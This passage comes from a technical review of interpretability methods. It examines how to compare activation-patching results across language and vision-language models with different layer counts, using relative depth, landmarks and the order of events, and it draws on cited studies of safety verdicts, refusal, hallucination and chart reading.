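The total number of layers also depends on which layers a researcher counts. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues count only those of the language model. If both language models followed a 24-layer vision encoder and its layers were counted too, the midpoints would move to 69/88 = 78.4% and 43/52 = 82.7%, which would reverse the order again. Leaving out the encoder makes more sense for a last-token curve, because the last token never passes through it.

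Cross-attention layers, by contrast, update the last token. If the 8 cross-attention layers among the 40 in Llama-3.2-Vision are evenly spaced, the state after 20 layers has passed through 16 ordinary layers and 4 cross-attention layers. Its relative depth is 50% whether or not the cross-attention layers are counted, but its layer number is 20 if they are counted and 16 if they are not. The choice therefore affects any comparison by layer number with a 32-layer text model.

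### Where a stage moves when a model has more layers

If one model has more layers than another, a stage could occur at the same layer number in both, at the same distance from the last layer, or at the same relative depth. The SSU-Bench experiments on several sizes of the same model can help decide between these possibilities. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the midpoint was layer 20 of 28 for both text and image pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, it was layer 16 for text pairs and 18 for image pairs. The table shows where the midpoint would be in the other sizes under each possibility.

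| Model | Same layer number | Same distance from the end | Same relative depth | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 36 layers | 20 | 28 | 25.7 | 26 (text and image) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 64 layers | 20 | 56 | 45.7 | 45 (text), 44 (image) |
| Gemma-3-12B, 48 layers, text pairs | 16 | 30 | 22.6 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 48 layers, image pairs | 18 | 32 | 25.4 | 26 |

In the Qwen family, the midpoint stays between 69% and 72% of the depth, and the other two rules fail badly. The 3-billion-parameter model is smaller than the 7-billion one but has eight more layers. Its midpoint comes six layers later, so the position follows the number of layers, not the number of parameters. This evidence comes from only three related models, and the result for the smallest is based on 25 text pairs and 20 image pairs.

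Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues say that the midpoint also keeps its relative depth in Gemma-3, where the values range from 47% to 54%. Constant relative depth fits the image pairs, but for text pairs its prediction is off by more than three layers. That error is wider than the 95% interval for the larger model's midpoint, which runs only from layer 25 to layer 26.

Relative depth differs between model families. The midpoints were at 64% to 68% in InternVL3-8B, 57% to 63% in Gemma-4-26B and 54% to 56% in Muse-Glimmer-30B. At 60% of the depth, copying the last-token state restores almost the full verdict in Gemma-3-12B but has almost no effect in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. An average across families, such as the 60% that Ma and colleagues reported for seven models, may therefore not describe any of them well.

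The smaller differences between families are less reliable. Copying safe states into unsafe runs on image pairs put the midpoint at 68.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 64.3% in InternVL3. Copying unsafe states into safe runs put it at 70.3% and 71.4%, so the direction of the copy alone can reverse the order of two models.

Two models can also match at one stage and differ at the next. On MSSBench, copying the activations of all the text tokens after the image, including the last, restored the verdict starting at 43% of the depth in InternVL3 and 42% in Gemma-3-12B. Copying only the last token's activations worked starting at 64% in InternVL3 and 52% in Gemma-3-12B. The information reached the text at about the same relative depth in both models, but the last token alone was enough much earlier in Gemma-3-12B.

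### Stages that drift apart

The dog/cat experiments of Thavarasa and Sukumar show the same problem in text models. For each model, their English results include the layer where copied states follow the truth value most closely and the first layer where they follow the answer word in at least 90% of cases.

| Event | Gemma-3-4B, 34 layers | Gemma-3-12B, 48 layers | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
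| Truth value strongest | 22 (65%) | 27 (56%) | 23 (64%) |
| Answer word begins | 23 (68%) | 32 (67%) | 30 (83%) |
| Layers between them | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Thavarasa and Sukumar say the truth-value stage is at "comparable relative depth" in the three models. But its relative depth differs by 8.5 percentage points between the two Gemma models, which is about four layers in the larger one. In Gemma-3-12B, 65% depth is layer 31, just before the model's copied states begin to follow the answer word.

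The answer word begins at almost the same relative depth in the two Gemma models, but this may be partly a coincidence of which language was tested. In the smaller model, the layer is the same in all six languages, while in the larger one it varies from 60% to 73% of the depth.

The distance between the two events doesn't scale with the number of layers either. Qwen3-8B has only two more layers than Gemma-3-4B, but its two events are seven layers apart instead of one, so no single conversion factor could align both events in both models.

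The SSU-Bench results further complicate the comparison for Gemma-3. The safety midpoint comes earlier in the smaller model (47% to 53%, compared with 54% in the larger one), but the truth-value stage comes later (65%, compared with 56%). These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different events on different tasks, but they suggest that a correction fitted on one task may make the comparison worse on another.

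### Comparing whole curves

Researchers can compare two models' full results, rather than single layers, by putting them on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues did this in their study of object hallucination, for vision-language models with 28 to 48 layers. They patched the output of each attention and feed-forward block and calculated how much its effect differed between correct and hallucinated answers. Components associated with hallucination were mainly in early layers and at the two ends of the network, while those associated with correct answers were in the middle and later layers.

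The researchers compared this coarse pattern in six pairs of models and found no significant difference in any pair (p = 0.23 to 1). They interpret this as a shared organisation, but the evidence is weak because each model had only 26 to 48 components that met their criteria, and a test on so few can miss a considerable difference.

On a finer scale, the models' layer profiles had little in common, with correlations ranging from −0.33 to 0.24. An equivalence test supported a negligible correlation for two of the six pairs of models. For the others, the data were inconclusive or suggested a moderate negative correlation. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 were no more alike than models from different families.

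Low correlations like these rule out matching single layers by relative depth, but not matching broad stages. Suppose each of two models has one layer with a large effect, at 50% of the depth in one and at 54% in the other. The correlation would be close to zero, though for most purposes the two models would have the same stage in the same place.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports much higher correlations between the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 36-layer InternVL3.5-8B. For each of nine changes to a bar chart or its question, the researchers copied the affected states at every layer and averaged the effect over 500 questions. They then interpolated the two models' curves to the same relative depths and found a mean correlation of about 0.90.

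This measure overstates how similar two models are, because the effect of copying image or question tokens must fall to zero by the last layer in any model. Two curves that start high and end at zero will correlate strongly even if they fall at different depths. Suppose the effect in the first model stays at 1 until 30% of the depth, then falls steadily to 0 at 70%, while in the second model the same fall starts at 50% of the depth and ends at 90%. The correlation is 0.87, although every part of the fall comes 20 percentage points of depth later in the second model, or about seven layers in a 36-layer model.

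The same paper contains a clear example of such a shift. For charts that differed in the scale of the vertical axis, the researchers located the layer at which copying the axis tokens had lost half of its initial effect. Measuring the loss relative to the initial effect allows for curves that start at different values. By the paper's formula, this layer was at 81% or 85% of the depth in Qwen2.5-VL, depending on how they matched regions of the picture to tokens, and at 66% in InternVL3.5. These depths correspond to layer 22 or 23 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-VL and layer 23 of the 36 in InternVL3.5, so the loss occurred at about the same layer number in both models but at different relative depths.

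### What the additional layers do

Relative depth would be a natural unit if a deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. Measurements by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues give some support to this idea. They measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's state in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. The first and last layers turned it by a large angle in every model, while the middle layers turned it by a small angle that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

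The smaller steps in deeper models suggest that a similar amount of change is spread over more layers. If deeper models instead kept the early layers of shallower ones and added new stages after them, models should match at equal layer numbers, at least near the input. The first and last layers have special roles, but excluding them barely changes the relative depth of a stage. A stage 70% of the way through the remaining layers would be at 68.6% of the full depth in a 28-layer model and at 69.4% in a 64-layer model.

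However, these angles are averages over ordinary text and don't show what the layers compute. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues think many middle layers do nearly the same thing and reduce the error by averaging. They cite several studies, including Csordás and colleagues (2025), which conclude that language models use their depth inefficiently, with many layers being redundant or making only small changes.

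The spread of decision layers at the last token also seems to grow less than proportionally with model depth. Every SSU-Bench text pair crossed one half within a layer of the midpoint in both the 28-layer InternVL3 and the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL. Proportional growth would make the spread about twice as large in the deeper model.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested whether layers depend on one another at all. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a state $h$, the influence of layer $i$ on a later layer $j$ is

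$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

Layer $i$'s influence on layer $j$ is zero if layer $j$ adds the same vector whether or not layer $i$ has run. The researchers divided the size of this influence by the size of what layer $j$ adds. They extended the measure to groups of up to six neighbouring layers by subtracting everything smaller groups could explain.

In all seven models, the influence grew during training for every group size. In Pythia-410M, it rose from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, removing this joint contribution also damaged the model's predictions more than removing a random vector of the same size. The number of layers stayed the same throughout training, so it cannot by itself determine how a model divides its computation between layers.

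Pythia-6.9B and Amber-7B both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, but they differed greatly on this measure for groups of six layers. Their final values were 1.40 and 0.37, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for pairs of layers. (The measure can exceed 1.) The cause is unclear, because the models differ in training data and the Amber checkpoints cover about nine times as many tokens.

Architecture also affects whether extra layers help. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with ten architectures and about 400 million parameters each, making the deeper models narrower to keep the size constant. With standard residual connections, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32, so the deeper model predicted text slightly less well. The loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections, which maintain several parallel residual streams, and from 2.751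 to 2.718 with Full AttnRes, in which each layer reads a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers.

These results make it doubtful that equal fractions of depth represent equal amounts of useful computation in different architectures. They don't show that extra layers are useless in a standard model, because the deeper models were also narrower.

The newer designs also change what a last-token copy does. In a model with Full AttnRes, replacing one layer's input leaves the recipient's earlier contributions in place, and the next layer can read them again. To match a normal residual-stream copy, the researcher has to replace the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. With hyper-connections, the copy has to include every stream. Wang and colleagues note that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, so this will matter for comparisons with recent models.

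### The same layer before and after a decision

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a false difference between two models that came from measuring both at the same layer. The experiment studied how Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B decide whether to refuse a request. Some patches added harmful content to a request's internal states and others removed it. An asymmetry score was positive if adding harmful content had the larger effect on refusal and negative if removing it did.

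At layer 16, the score was 0.82 in Llama and −0.20 in OLMo, a difference of 1.03 before rounding (95% interval 0.16 to 1.61). Llama therefore appeared easy to push into refusing and hard to push back, unlike OLMo. Both models have 32 layers, so neither layer count nor the formula for relative depth can explain the result.

A sweep over layers suggested another explanation. In Llama, removing harmful content lowered the tendency to refuse at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16 (−0.014). In OLMo, the same patch still had a strong effect at layer 16 (−0.62). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's decision was already settled by layer 16 and OLMo's was not. At layer 12, before either model's decision was settled, the change was −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo, a difference of only 0.26.

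This is good evidence that the original comparison was misleading, but the corrected difference is uncertain. The paper gives no interval for 0.26, and two experiments at layer 12 in Llama found different effects for removing harm (−0.11 and −0.57). OLMo's score was also −0.20 at layer 16 but −0.54 at layer 12, although the model had not clearly committed to a decision at either layer. Layer 12 may be just before the decision in Llama and well before it in OLMo. A stricter comparison would measure each model at the same stage before it commits.

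Even within one model, a score can change with depth because the size of the internal states changes. In an earlier paper, Reblitz-Richardson reported that a measure of the fragility of a model's representations differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between early and late layers. Correcting for the size of the states at each layer reduced the factor to about 2. Transfer avoids this problem because it is measured against the same gap at every layer. Steering with a vector of fixed length doesn't, because the same vector changes a small state proportionally more than a large one.

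### Separating depth from size, data and architecture

A Qwen model and a Gemma model differ in number of layers, width, training data and architecture. If their midpoints also differ, the experiment can't show which of these is responsible. Adding more matched pairs narrows the interval for each model but doesn't help identify the cause, because there are still only two models.

Some existing models are easier to compare. According to Liu and colleagues, InternVL3-8B has 28 layers and a language model from the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has 28 layers, so layer numbers in the two models can be compared without conversion. The midpoint in InternVL3-8B was layer 19 for text pairs and 18 for image pairs, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was layer 20 for both. The models have different vision encoders and training, but their midpoints differ by only one or two layers, less than the difference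 between the Qwen and Gemma families.

Researchers could use the Pythia models to separate width from depth in text tasks. The layer counts and state sizes below come from Kim and Lim.

| Pythia models | Layers | Size of each state | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1.4B | 24 and 24 | 1,024 and 2,048 | width |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 and 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 | width |
| 1B and 1.4B | 16 and 24 | 2,048 and 2,048 | number of layers |

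If relative depth is the right unit, a midpoint at layer 10 of the 16-layer model should be at layer 15 in both 24-layer models. The third comparison isn't perfect, because the models also divide their states differently between attention heads. The task also has to be easy enough for all of them. Intermediate checkpoints of each model would show whether the midpoint moves during training while the architecture stays fixed.

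### Comparisons that rely less on relative depth

One alternative is to align the models by their own landmarks. If $l_a$ and $l_b$ are two events that a researcher has located in each model, a layer's position between them is

$$s = \frac{l - l_a}{l_b - l_a}$$

The onset and saturation layers are natural reference points for comparing models when transfer rises gradually. But if transfer jumps within a layer or two, there are almost no layers between them to align, so the reference points have to come from patching different token positions. In the MSSBench results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, patching the text after the image becomes sufficient to transfer the decision at layer 31, and patching the last token alone becomes sufficient at layer 44. The corresponding layers in Gemma-3-12B are 20 and 25.

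Suppose a researcher finds something interesting at layer 38 in the Qwen model. This layer is just over halfway between that model's landmarks, and the same position between Gemma-3's landmarks is about layer 23. Matching layers by their fraction of total depth would instead give layer 28 or 29, which comes after the last token in Gemma-3 has become decisive.

Thavarasa and Sukumar used a simple version of this method when they searched for a general instruction. In each model, they searched at the layer where the copied state begins to follow the answer word. If they had used the smaller Gemma's relative depth to choose the layer in Qwen, they would have searched at layer 24, where the state still mainly carries the truth value, and so would have tested a different stage in each model.

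Alignment forces the landmarks to match, so it can't show whether they occur at the same depth. The result also depends on how precisely the researcher has located them. In Gemma-3, where the landmarks are only five layers apart, an error of one layer can move the result by a fifth of the distance between them.

The order of events can be compared across models without any conversion. The truth value comes before the answer word in all three models that Thavarasa and Sukumar studied. For bar charts, in both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, copying the legend or the name of the data series loses its effect at an earlier relative depth than copying the bar or the axis. The order of the bar and the axis differs between the two models. In Qwen2.5-VL, the bar tokens lose half of their effect about six layers before the axis tokens, while in InternVL3.5 the axis tokens do so one layer before the bar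 tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* therefore does not claim that the models first measure the height and then apply the scale.

Agreement about order is weak evidence when there are only a few events. By chance, two models will agree on the order of two events half of the time and on the order of three events one sixth of the time. Some orders are also nearly guaranteed. For example, copying all the text after the image includes copying the last token, so it should rarely start to work at a later layer than copying the last token alone.

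For many questions, it is better to measure two properties in each model and compare the difference between them across models. Both measurements then share the same layer numbering, number of layers, size and training, so the comparison requires no assumption about what a relative depth such as 60% means. Across the eight models that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested, the midpoints ranged from 47% to 72% of the depth, but within each model the text and image midpoints were never more than two layers apart. In the three models tested on both safety and perception questions, the midpoints for the two kinds of question were also at most two layers apart.

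Whichever comparison researchers use, they should report the original layers and intervals as well as percentages. An interval of layers 18 to 19 in a 28-layer model becomes 64.3% to 67.9%, while layers 44 to 45 in a 64-layer model become 68.8% to 70.3%. The first interval looks wider in percentages, but both cover two adjacent layers.
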